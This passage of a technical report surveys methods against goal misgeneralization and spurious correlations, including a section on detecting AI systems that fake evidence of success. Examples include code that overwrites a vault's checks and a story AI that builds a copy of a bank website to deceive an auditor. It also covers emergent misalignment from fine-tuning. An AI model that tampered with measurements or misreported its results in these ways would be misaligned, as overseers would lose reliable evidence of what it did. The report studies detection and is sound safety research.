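| Weighted average | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Weighted sum of logarithms | 70% | 30% | 58% |

Using logarithms lowers expected success by 12 points but avoids failing completely in one of the two cases. That may make sense if failure would be catastrophic, but not if it would only mean a low score. Armstrong described the sum of logarithms as a placeholder to build on and did not claim that it would always work.

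### What a mixture assumes

A mixture of goals is useful only if it includes the intended goal. If ACE had produced "go right" and "go to the wall" as its two reward functions, averaging them would have given the agent no reason to collect the coin. Armstrong told Filan in an interview that most of the problem is solved once the right extrapolation is among the candidates. Armstrong also called asking a person a stopgap for current systems and mentioned conservative mixtures as one alternative.

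The scores also have to be comparable. The coin is worth 10 in Langosco and colleagues' version of CoinRun and 1 in Armstrong and colleagues', and both numbers are arbitrary. In the first example above, doubling every score on the second goal changes the averages to 0.80 and 0.90, which reverses the preference. Doubling doesn't affect the ranking by sums of logarithms, because it adds the same amount, ln 2, to both sums. But that ranking depends on where zero is. If we instead add 1 to every score on the second goal, the averages keep their order and the sums of logarithms swap theirs. The logarithm of zero is also minus infinity, so a single candidate goal that nothing can achieve would make every way of playing look infinitely bad.

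The goals must also be achievable together, which can depend on small details of the rules. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built two maze games in which a mouse should find a piece of cheese. In one, the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, so "go to the corner" is the other candidate goal. The game ends when the mouse gets the cheese, so a hedging mouse can often visit the corner first. In the other, the cheese nearly always lies on a dish, and reaching either one ends the game, so the mouse has to choose between them when the two are apart.

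Some goals are directly opposed. Filan gave the example of someone who wants a high bank balance. The evidence so far also fits someone who wants a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and a low balance after that. Once it reaches that length, whatever is good under one goal is equally bad under the other, so every outcome scores the same on their average. Armstrong agreed that conservative mixtures don't work for strictly opposed goals. The proposed remedy was to disregard goals that flip for no apparent reason, because they are more complex, other human values don't behave like that, and people would say they don't want that. Filan suggested that this amounts to having a prior over concepts.

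Hedging therefore reduces the need to choose, but someone still has to decide which goals go into the mixture and how much weight each one gets. The prudent CoinRun agent gave its two goals equal weight. That is a reasonable starting point with two plausible candidates, but it would be a strange choice for the person with the bank account.

### Minimax regret: looking for levels where the goals differ

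Abdel Sadek and colleagues take a different approach, for cases where the new situations do come with rewards. They train their agent on levels that separate the intended goal from the other candidate, so the reward shows which goal is right. But such levels may be very rare.

To see why rarity matters, suppose a share α of the training levels separates the two goals, and scores run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner gets the best possible score in the other levels and loses at most 1 in each separating level, so its average score is within α of the best possible (within 0.01 if α is 1%). Real training is never perfect, and if it can stop anywhere within ε of the best score, it can produce this mouse whenever α ≤ ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the mouse may then do badly wherever separating levels are common.

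Their alternative replaces the average score with *regret*, the difference between the best score possible in a level and the score that the agent gets:

regret = (best possible score) − (agent's score).

During training, an adversary (another part of the training program) searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent learns to reduce its regret in those levels. The method is called minimax regret because it aims to minimize the maximum regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary supplies more of these levels until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

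An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. If training gets the agent within ε of that minimum, its regret is at most ε on any mixture of levels, including any it meets later. This guarantee is weaker if the agent sees only part of the level, because it may then have to act without knowing which level it is in.

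Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried having the adversary look for levels where the agent scores badly, but this failed because the adversary can choose mazes in which a wall cuts off the cheese. Every agent scores zero there and learns nothing. The regret in such a maze is also zero, because no agent could have done better, so an adversary that maximises regret is not rewarded for choosing it.

The experiments used the two cheese games and a third in which the mouse collects keys to open chests. In that game, training levels mostly have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. The test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that still collects every key wastes time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of separating levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% as reference points, then tested the agents on separating levels.

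| Game | Intended goal | Other candidate | Share of separating levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | about 10% |

Below these shares, ordinarily trained agents still played well but pursued the wrong goal. In the corner game, every version of the regret method learned the right goal when 1% of levels were separating levels, and some needed fewer.

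How well the method worked depended on the adversary. One adversary, robust PLR, stores and replays high-regret levels, so it can use a separating level only after encountering one. Another, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels. With an exact measure of regret, ACCEL was robust in all three games even when only 1 training level in 100,000 separated the goals. In the main experiments, its alterations could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one. When the researchers lifted this restriction, for example by letting ACCEL move the cheese, the agent learned the right goal even with no separating levels in the original set.

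The exact measure of regret used a program that computed the best possible score in each level, and such a program would rarely be available outside simple games. The practical version estimates that score as the highest one the agent has ever achieved in the level. This went wrong for keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. When a level has few chests, the agent seldom gets a high score by luck, so the estimate stays too low and understates the regret.

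The adversary in this method does part of the detection step by finding levels where pursuing the wrong goal earns less reward. Unlike DivDis or ACE, it needs the true reward to find these levels, because regret is a shortfall in that reward. The method never has to maintain two candidate goals or determine which one is right. If the designers had wanted the mouse to go to the corner, they would have rewarded reaching the corner in the levels that separate the two goals, and the same training would have produced a corner-seeking mouse.

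Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent can train in separating levels once the adversary has found them, and that the reward in those levels reliably reflects the true goal. Both assumptions are easy to satisfy in a maze game, where the programmer wrote a rule that rewards reaching the cheese wherever it is. They are harder to satisfy when people have checked the reward only in ordinary situations, because the separating levels are the rare cases nobody had in mind. If the reward is wrong there, an adversary that seeks out high regret could concentrate training on the mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain in such levels and look for ways to act safely despite it.

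## ACE and measurement tampering: assuming which way the classifiers disagree

The version of ACE that Daniels and colleagues published in September 2025 works on images and text. Most of their tests use true test labels to determine which candidate classifier counts as the intended one. One test, on faked measurements, doesn't need these labels because the researchers assume which way the candidates will disagree.

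### Disagreeing on a chosen share of the inputs

Like DivDis, ACE trains two heads that share a body and fit the source labels. It trains the heads to disagree confidently only on the target inputs where they already come closest to disagreeing, whereas DivDis and D-BAT apply their disagreement terms to all target inputs. The experimenter sets the number of inputs ACE selects by assuming a minimum disagreement rate.

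Two heads can disagree in two directions. On a given input, the probability that the first answers 0 and the second answers 1 is p₁(0)p₂(1), and the probability of the reverse is p₁(1)p₂(0). ACE ranks a batch of inputs by each of these and takes the top few from each list. An input chosen for the first direction adds

−log p₁(0) − log p₂(1)

to the loss, and one chosen for the second adds −log p₁(1) − log p₂(0). All other target inputs add nothing.

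In the invented batch below, the assumed minimum is 20% in each direction, so ACE picks one photograph out of five for each.

| Photograph | Head 1, chance of "cow" | Head 2, chance of "cow" | Chance of cow/camel | Chance of camel/cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 98% | 97% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Camel on sand | 3% | 2% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Cow on sand | 80% | 30% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Camel on grass | 35% | 70% | 0.11 | 0.46 |
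| Blurry animal | 55% | 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |

It picks the cow on sand and the camel on grass, with penalties of 0.58 and 0.79. If training moves the heads' outputs to 95% and 5% on the cow on sand, that penalty falls to 0.10. D-BAT would penalise the cow on sand by 0.48 and the cow on grass by 3.0, so its largest penalty would fall on a photograph that both heads classify correctly.

ACE is a form of self-training, which trains a network on its own predictions, so early mistakes can reinforce themselves. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes this risk for two other self-training methods, in which misleading correlations can produce wrong labels that spread errors through training. ACE reduces the risk by starting with a minimum of zero and raising it on each pass through the data.

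Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of concepts reaches the lowest possible loss exactly when the assumed minimum disagreement rate is no higher than the true rate in each direction. The correct pair can then fill every place on the lists with inputs on which the concepts really disagree. If the assumed minimum is too high, some places go to inputs on which the concepts agree, and these raise the correct pair's loss. With DivDis and D-BAT, the correct pair reaches the lowest loss only at one particular disagreement rate for each method.

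Other pairs of heads may also reach the lowest loss. If the true rate is 50% and the assumed minimum is 10%, the heads can reach it by disagreeing on a tenth of the inputs and wrongly agreeing on many others. In the experiments, ACE beat the other methods when the assumed minimum was correct and fairly close to the true rate.

### Clusters and clean concepts

Self-training usually assumes that inputs form clusters, that each cluster has a single label, and that few inputs lie between clusters. Daniels and colleagues expect the boundaries of human concepts to lie in these sparse regions. (The natural abstraction hypothesis is a broader idea of this kind.) A head that used a mixture of animal and background might have a boundary through the middle of the cows on sand, and would give many of them a probability near 50%. ACE penalises probabilities near 50% on the inputs it picks, which pushes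 the boundary out of the cluster and the head towards a cleaner concept.

Daniels and colleagues built this structure into their version of the DivDis toy problem. They put a tight cluster of points in the middle of each quadrant instead of spreading the points evenly, so a diagonal boundary cuts through two clusters while a vertical or horizontal one passes between them.

Even with perfect clusters, more than two candidates are possible, because the source labels determine the answers for cows on grass and camels on sand but not for the other two clusters.

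| Candidate | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | cow | camel |
| Background | camel | cow |
| "Cow" only if both point to cow | camel | camel |
| "Cow" if either points to cow | cow | cow |

The last two candidates disagree exactly as often as the animal and background classifiers do, but always in the same direction. Requiring a minimum amount of disagreement in each direction rules this pair out, while requiring only a minimum total does not.

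Daniels and colleagues used separate minimums on their three artificial datasets and a combined one on the three realistic ones, where disagreements are much more common in one direction than the other. In the celebrity photographs, for example, when half of the target images break the usual pattern of hair colour and gender, 49% of all target images break it in one direction and 1% in the other. Splitting the minimum evenly would require more disagreements in the rarer direction than exist. The choice between separate and combined minimums had a large effect on accuracy, and making it well takes some knowledge of the target data.

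### Which head is which

The paper's formal goal is a set of heads that reproduces the whole set of concepts under *some* matching of heads to concepts. The learner does not know the matching, and no part of training identifies which head is the bird classifier. The loss can't do so because, if two trained heads swap places, both still fit the source labels and the total disagreement penalty stays the same, provided that both directions of disagreement have the same minimum or share one.

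To score the heads, Daniels and colleagues use true test labels to match them to concepts. They advise practitioners to use a few target labels instead, which should take little effort when the heads are clean.

ACE does make other choices without target labels, and it helps to list the two kinds together.

| Choice | Information used |
|---|---|
| Learning rate, weight of the disagreement term, when to stop | Source labels and unlabelled target inputs |
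| One combined minimum or two separate ones | Knowledge of how balanced the dataset is |
| Minimum disagreement rate in the main tests | Fixed by the researchers at 10% or 50% |
| Automatic choice of the minimum | Unlabelled inputs, with a cut-off set using test results |
| Which head counts as the bird classifier | True test labels |

The first row is an improvement on earlier practice, since D-BAT was tuned with labels from the target setting. ACE's loss on held-out data, including unlabelled target inputs, correlated almost perfectly with its test accuracy. Its loss on the source labels alone was misleading, because a better fit tended to go with worse test results. But the near-perfect correlation is for the pair of heads after the oracle has matched them to concepts, so it doesn't help decide which head to deploy.

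The automatic method runs ACE with many minimums and keeps the highest one that does not raise the loss much. Daniels and colleagues call their cut-off ad hoc and say they chose it knowing the true rate and the test accuracy.

On the original Waterbirds dataset, where the training images include some exceptions, both heads learned from the bird labels only.

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group bird accuracy |
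|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, minimum 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

The clearest gain is in background accuracy, where ACE with a 50% minimum is almost 18 points ahead of DivDis. This would matter if the background were the intended concept. The paper's main text also describes ACE's worst-group accuracy as substantially higher than DivDis's, but the table caption describes the two as comparable. The caption's description is safer, because the gap is 3 points and DivDis varied by about 8 points between runs.

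Setting the minimum disagreement rate close to the actual rate improved results more than choosing ACE over DivDis. Bird and background disagree on about half of the target images, so a minimum of 10% is correct but far below the actual rate. With that minimum, ACE's worst-group accuracy was barely above that of an ordinary network.

On the fully correlated version of Waterbirds and on the celebrity photographs, DivDis was better at the intended concept than at the misleading one, even though neither concept appears in its loss and ordinary networks tend to learn the misleading one. A method can evidently be biased towards one concept without anyone having chosen that bias.

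### Diamonds, profits and faked measurements

The paper's last experiment concerns an AI system that might fake evidence of its own success. The problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine on screen, whatever has happened.

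*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets. Each contains a trusted set, where the measurements always match the true outcome, and an untrusted set, where they may not. When all measurements indicate success, the case is a *real positive* if the outcome is good and a *fake positive* if it is bad.

One dataset contains short Python programs about a vault, a list that initially contains a diamond. Code for a protector and a robber changes the list, and three checks then report its greatest shine, greatest hardness and contents. In one fake positive, the robber's code replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector's code has overwritten the functions behind the other two checks. The classifier must predict from the program whether the diamond is still there.

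The other dataset that Daniels and colleagues used contains stories that the language model GPT-4 wrote about an AI with a profit target. GPT-4 also predicts what an auditor would find on the bank's website, in a phone call to the bank and in the transaction records. The true outcome is GPT-4's answer to whether the bank account really holds the money. In one fake positive, the AI plans to build a copy of the bank's website and trick the auditor into using it.

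This has the same structure as the cow problem. "The diamond is in the vault" and "all the checks report a diamond" are completely correlated in the trusted set, but in fake positives all the checks report a diamond that isn't there. Of the vault's untrusted training programs, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, and in the other half at least one check reports no diamond.

### One direction is enough to choose a head

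Daniels and colleagues assume that the agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so the measurements and the truth disagree only when the measurements indicate success but the outcome is bad. They keep only the half of the ACE loss that covers this case, which trains the first head to output "no" and the second to output "yes" on the inputs the loss selects.

Without the other half, the heads are no longer interchangeable. The head that answers "no" where the heads disagree must be the one that detects the true outcome, so nobody has to label an untrusted case to find it. Daniels had earlier stated this idea in an online comment as a rule to choose the probe (a small classifier trained on a network's internal features) that predicts success less often. In the vault data, a perfect diamond detector would answer "yes" to 40% of the untrusted programs, and a perfect predictor of the checks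 would answer "yes" to 50%.

In the two-world argument, the assumption is a prior that assigns zero probability to the world where the other head is the intended one. It is based on knowing why people take measurements and why an AI might fake them. But someone who wanted to predict the auditor's findings would need the other head.

*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), by members of the benchmark team, argues that extra assumptions are always necessary when a supervisor understands a situation less well than the system it supervises. They write that training the system to be confident and consistent is not enough if its representation of what humans think is more prominent than its representation of what is true. They put more hope in the particular structure of tampering.

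The one-way assumption holds almost by definition in another of the benchmark's datasets, where the measurements are tests of a computer program. A correct program passes every correct test, but a wrong one may pass them too. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Daniels and colleagues did not try ACE on this dataset, where no technique in the original study clearly beat the simplest baselines.

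### The scores

The benchmark's AUC compares only real and fake positives. Daniels and colleagues averaged their results over eight runs. Probing for evidence of tampering, a method from the original benchmark, did best on both datasets, with an AUC of 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within one percentage point of it on the vault. On the stories, ACE scored lower than the probe but well above DivDis and the simple baselines.

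The probe's examples of tampering are failed attempts. If one check reports a diamond and another does not, someone has probably tampered with the measurements. Roger and colleagues train the probe to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, and hope that successful tampering resembles failed tampering inside the network. This method uses the individual measurements on the untrusted set, and ACE does not use them. Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE may therefore be useful against an agent skilled enough to leave no traces of a failed attempt.

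Both methods start from a network already trained to predict the measurements, including those on the untrusted set. ACE does without untrusted measurements only in its own stage of training, so the comparison is less one-sided than it sounds.

The probe also did badly on a version of the stories, made by Roger and colleagues, in which the text states outright whether the auditor will find evidence of tampering. Apparently, the probe had learned to predict whether the auditor would find evidence instead of whether tampering had occurred, because its training examples had not distinguished the two.

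Small differences between the scores may not be meaningful. The same probe scored only 0.95 and 0.86 in the original study, and Daniels and colleagues suspect that random variation in the starting network explains the change. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many ways of flagging inputs that a network processes unusually and found none effective across all models and tasks.

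The vault test also can't distinguish a diamond detector from a tampering detector. Sometimes the code interferes with a check but the diamond is still in place. Roger and colleagues left those cases out of the test set, reasoning that either kind of detector could remove an AI's incentive to tamper. In the scored programs, the diamond is therefore in place exactly when the code hasn't interfered with a check, so a high AUC is no evidence of which one ACE's head learned to detect.

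### When real successes look like failures

The assumption that the intended classifier gives fewer positive answers can fail on chest X-rays. If a chest drain is treated as a measurement of whether a patient has a collapsed lung, the measurement is wrongly negative for a patient whose collapsed lung is untreated. In an emergency department, a lung classifier therefore answers "yes" more often than a drain classifier, so choosing the head with fewer positive answers would deploy the drain detector.

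The assumption may also be only partly true. Roger and colleagues say that a good outcome in the benchmark "almost always" comes with positive measurements, and some of the story prompts describe hackers who try to make the auditor think the AI missed its financial target, whether or not it did. If the hackers succeed when the AI has met its target, the measurements indicate failure despite the good outcome.

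Let f be the share of untrusted cases that are fake positives, h the share that are hidden successes, and m the assumed minimum. The one-way loss trains the first head to answer "no" and the second "yes" on a share m of the cases. If the first head detects the true outcome and the second predicts the measurements, this pattern occurs at the fake positives, so the pair can reach zero loss if f ≥ m. With the roles swapped, the pattern occurs at the hidden successes, so the swapped pair can reach zero loss if h ≥ m. The loss therefore assigns the roles correctly when

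h < m ≤ f.

Counting positive answers is a weaker test. It picks the right head whenever h < f, provided the heads have learned the two concepts.

| Fake positives | Hidden successes | Roles that reach zero loss (m = 10%) | Head with fewer positive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | Correct | True outcome |
| 10% | 4% | Correct | True outcome |
| 15% | 12% | Correct or swapped | True outcome |
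| 0% | 10% | Swapped | Measurements |

So the method can tolerate some hidden successes. In the third row, raising the minimum to 14% would leave only the correct roles, but to choose that minimum an overseer would have to know roughly how common both kinds of case are. Daniels and colleagues used a minimum of 10% on a benchmark where fake positives make up about 10% of the untrusted data. Nobody would know the share of fake positives for a real AI system whose tampering had gone unnoticed.

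The benchmark score leaves out every case with a negative measurement, so it can't show whether hidden successes cause trouble. Roger and colleagues justify this by the purpose of the test, since giving an AI too little reward for working code that looks broken does less harm than rewarding faulty code that looks fine. This is reasonable for training an AI to write code, but in the X-ray example the hidden cases are the dangerous ones.

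Daniels, reviewing the benchmark in January 2025, doubted that people could build measurements that are reliable when not tampered with for most of the important tasks they will want AI systems to perform, but still considered tampering an important problem to work on.

### Heads that disagree about something else

Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement alone does not always lead to the intended concept, because both heads may fit the source labels and still learn to disagree over an unrelated feature. They consider this more likely in the tampering test than in their image tests, because the whole untrusted set is harder than the trusted one.

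In the stories, writing style could be such a feature. Every trusted prompt included an instruction for GPT-4 to use very simple language, and most untrusted prompts did not. A head could learn to output "yes" only if both the measurements would be positive and the story is in simple language. It would fit every trusted label and disagree with the measurement head only in the expected direction. It would also output "yes" less often than a correct detector, so the rule for choosing a head would favour it, even though it would output "no" for nearly every real success in the untrusted set.

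ACE's good score on the stories is evidence that this did not happen there on a large scale. But the difference in style and difficulty does cause errors. In the original study, some probes trained on the trusted stories ranked fake successes *above* real ones more often than not. Daniels and colleagues propose adding a penalty that keeps the network's internal features similar for trusted and untrusted inputs, which would make it harder for a head to rely on the difference between the two sets.

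## Choosing without new labels: simplicity, language models and natural concepts

Daniels and colleagues could choose a head for the faked measurements without target labels because they assumed that tampering only makes an outcome look better. Few problems allow such an assumption, so other methods that do without target labels rely on a more general prior over concepts, such as a preference for simple rules, a preference against them, or a language model's prediction of what the task is.

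### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that some preference of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a gemmologist has examined many emeralds before some future time *t*, and all of them were green. Goodman invented the word *grue* for anything that is examined before *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is then grue as well as green. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains, these observations support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But the two hypotheses make incompatible predictions about emeralds first examined after *t*.

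In this report's terms, green and grue are completely correlated in the source data, and every emerald first examined after *t* is a disagreement point.

Grue's definition mentions a time, but whether that is a reason to reject it is disputed, because which definitions mention a time depends on which words a language treats as basic. If "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours, were the basic words, speakers would have to define green as "examined before *t* and grue, or otherwise bleen", which mentions a time. *The New Riddle of Induction*, a forum post, replies that a neutral perspective exists, and that people can have some confidence, though not certainty, that theirs is the neutral one. One argument for this view is that a colour sensor can separate green from blue without a clock, but would need one to separate grue from bleen.

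Goodman's answer was *entrenchment*. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in almost none, so when the evidence fits both hypotheses equally well, we should choose the one with the better-entrenched word. Howard Kahane's *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this doesn't solve the problem. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, objects that facts about which words are entrenched are no easier to access than facts about which classes matter in nature.

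Entrenchment, if it works, rules out "cow until 2030 and camel afterwards", but it is little help in choosing between "cow" and "grass", which are both old words with long records of successful use. Goodman's theory has a category for such ties. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence and neither has the better-entrenched word, the theory doesn't select either.

### Simplicity and imperfect people

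Simplicity seems a more objective criterion than the history of a word. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, tested how much it helps with a related problem, inferring what people want from what they do. People make mistakes, so a learner has to infer both a reward function *R*, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a *planner* *p*, which turns *R* into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. A pair fits if *p*(*R*) equals the observed behaviour.

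Suppose someone buys cigarettes every morning.

| What the person wants | How the person acts on it |
|---|---|
| To smoke | Always picks the best option |
| Not to smoke | Always picks the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | Buys cigarettes whatever the reward function |
| Not to smoke | Plans sensibly, but gives in to cravings |

All four pairs predict the same purchases. If they also agree about everything else the person does, watching for longer won't distinguish them. That would make this problem worse than the cow problem, where the concepts disagree on at least one case. An assistant would still act very differently depending on which pair it used, from stocking up on cigarettes to hiding them.

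Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They show that one of the silly explanations is always among the simplest. Take any pair (*p*, *R*) that fits. Applying *p* to *R* gives the person's behaviour, and from that behaviour a short program can build a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Combine it with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, and

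K(always picks the best, wants whatever was done) ≤ K(*p*, *R*) + *c*,

where *c* is the length of the few extra instructions. A similar argument shows that reversing both the reward function and the planner changes the length by at most *c*. "Wants health and pursues it clumsily" is therefore about as simple as "wants illness and avoids it clumsily".

How damaging this is depends on *c*. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, so if the reversal adds five bits, the prior still favours the sensible pair by 32 to 1. Explanations far shorter than the sensible one are a more serious threat. A sensible account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. If this makes it 100 bits longer than "wants whatever was done", the odds against it are about 10³⁰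 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann give several reasons to expect such a gap, but they state it as a conjecture.

The result also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because a specially designed one could express the right pair as a single symbol. As with green and grue, which option is simplest depends on the language used to describe them.

Labels raise the same difficulty. If a hospital's records count a collapsed lung only when someone inserted a drain, the staff may have meant to record collapsed lungs and overlooked the untreated ones, or they may have meant to record drains and made no mistakes. The second explanation is simpler, but it may still be the wrong one for an emergency department.

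People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They also conclude that these assumptions go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation.

### Distrusting the rule that most examples follow

The opposite prior is that the easy, widely shared rule is the unwanted one. Pagliardini and colleagues chose not to assume this when ordering D-BAT's networks, but Kumar's *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) bases a method on it.

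Kumar proposes that a fully trained network classifies most Waterbirds images by a shared rule, the background, and memorises the exceptions one by one. Memorised answers should be fragile, so the method blurs each training image enough to destroy fine detail while preserving coarse shapes and colours, and flags the image if the network's answer changes.

| Training images | Number | Share flagged |
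|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

Kumar then divides each type of bird into flagged and unflagged images and retrains the network, sampling all four groups equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the groups came from true labels for bird and background. The method achieved about four-fifths of the gain from true labels, even though 293 of the 462 flagged images were not exceptions.

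Kumar's method is also convenient because nobody has to decide when during training to look for exceptions. Older methods such as JTT look early in training, and someone has to choose when, usually with the help of group-labelled validation images. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that validation sets may contain too few exceptions for such tuning to be reliable. However, the evidence for Kumar's method so far comes from one training run on one dataset, with one strength of blur.

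The information that favours the bird comes from the 240 exceptions, each of which has a bird label. The fully correlated version of Waterbirds has no exceptions. The method would probably still flag some fragile images there, but giving them more weight would not train the network to use the bird rather than the background.

Even when the data contain exceptions, the method has to assume that the exceptions are labelled correctly. Labellers who were sorting the photographs by terrain, but mistakenly labelled 5% of them by the bird, could have produced exactly the same dataset. The 240 exceptions would then be mistakes, and the retraining would teach the network to reproduce them.

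Using blur also relies on the assumption that the shortcut stays recognisable. A blurred forest or lake usually does, so answers based on the background stay the same. If the shortcut were a fine detail, such as a small hospital tag on an X-ray, the blur might erase it and cause the majority of images to be flagged instead.

### Asking a language model what the task requires

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gets its prior from a language model. It gives the model batches of training texts without their labels and asks for surface patterns that are "not logically necessary" for the task. The model writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK keeps the patterns that correlate with a particular label in two separate parts of the data, then tests whether a classifier depends on them by having a language model edit the pattern out of a text without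 changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for that label falls, the classifier was using the pattern. The surviving patterns define the groups for rebalanced retraining.

This prior is informative. On a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, a search based on word statistics returned only insults. The language model's patterns included words for six of the eight groups of people that the dataset tracks, such as Muslims and black people, although it had no access to those annotations. Most people would recognise that treating a mention of Muslims as a sign of toxicity is a mistake, and the language model's output matched that judgement. Retraining with these patterns raised the worst-group accuracy of BERT, an older language model, from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier work reached with hand-labelled groups.

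But the language model's suggestions may not match the labellers' understanding of the task. For film reviews, it proposed words such as "superb" and "stupid" as unnecessary for telling positive reviews from negative ones. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that such words are what the task measures. The editing test rejected these patterns because removing them hardly changed the classifier's predictions.

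For toxic comments, the list included "idiot", "stupid" and similar terms, and this time the test confirmed the pattern. Removing the insults, along with any other listed patterns in the same comment, lowered the classifier's probability of toxicity by about 67 percentage points, the largest effect of the ten patterns. UNMASK therefore counts insults as a shortcut, though many people would say they are a large part of what makes a comment toxic. The test only measures whether the classifier depends on a pattern, and the language model had already marked this one as unnecessary before the test.

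Ravuru and Srivastava compared UNMASK's patterns with those from word statistics. With one retraining technique, UNMASK's patterns led to better accuracy on harmless comments about all eight groups, but worse accuracy on toxic ones. The better choice of patterns may therefore depend on whether a moderator worries more about silencing people or about abuse.

UNMASK in its present form would fail under complete correlation. Before editing any text, it checks examples that contain the pattern but have a different label, and under complete correlation there are none. An optional filter adds to the problem by discarding patterns that occur in nearly every example of a class, on the assumption that they are probably part of the class's definition. For example, if every cow in an archive stood on grass, the filter would discard grass as a pattern.

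We could still ask a language model directly about the cows, and it would probably choose the animal. If we told it that the photographs were for a survey of grazing land, it ought to choose the background. The photographs are the same in both cases, so the better its answers are, the more it is using what it has learned about people's purposes.

### Treating surprise as a sign of a shortcut

*Fine-tuning* is the further training of a trained model on a smaller dataset, and it can have side effects. In one experiment, a language model fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, a result known as *emergent misalignment*. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) explain this as a case of correlated concepts. Every training example contains both a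 task, writing flawed code, and a persona, a programmer with malicious intent.

Their method, GRASP, needs no labels for the persona. It relies on a difference in how the two should change the model's weights. The persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while a complex task involves many skills that push in different directions. GRASP therefore fine-tunes the model once as a trial and finds the strongest single direction in the resulting change to each weight matrix, given by two unit vectors *u* and *v*. It then starts again from the original model and removes that direction from each gradient *g*, the change that training would otherwise make:

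g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ,

where ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of *g* lies along that direction.

A theorem in the paper says when this finds the persona. Let *S* be the average strength of the persona's push, *T* the strength of the task's average push, and *r* the number of directions over which the task's push is spread about equally. On a scale where 1 means that GRASP has found the persona's direction exactly, the match is at least

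1 − 2T / (S√r),

minus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. If the task's push is a tenth as strong as the persona's and is spread over 25 directions, the match is at least 0.96. If it is five times as strong, the formula gives −1, which guarantees nothing.

| Fine-tuning data | Side effect | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Misaligned answers to general questions | 4.0% | 0.0% |
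| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Right-leaning financial advice | Right-leaning answers on other topics (33.6% before fine-tuning) | 47.3% | 39.7% |

The fine-tuned model also kept nearly all of its skill at the task, writing flawed code in 92.3% of tests, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. GRASP even did better than a version that used labelled answers to find the persona's direction. After two passes through the data, 3.3% of that version's answers were still misaligned.

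The prior is in an assumption that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call "Spurious means surprising". A factor counts as spurious if the original model did not associate it with the task, because learning the association then takes a large and consistent change. They support this with an experiment in which the same flawed code caused no emergent misalignment when it appeared as teaching material, where insecure code is less surprising than when a programmer hides it.

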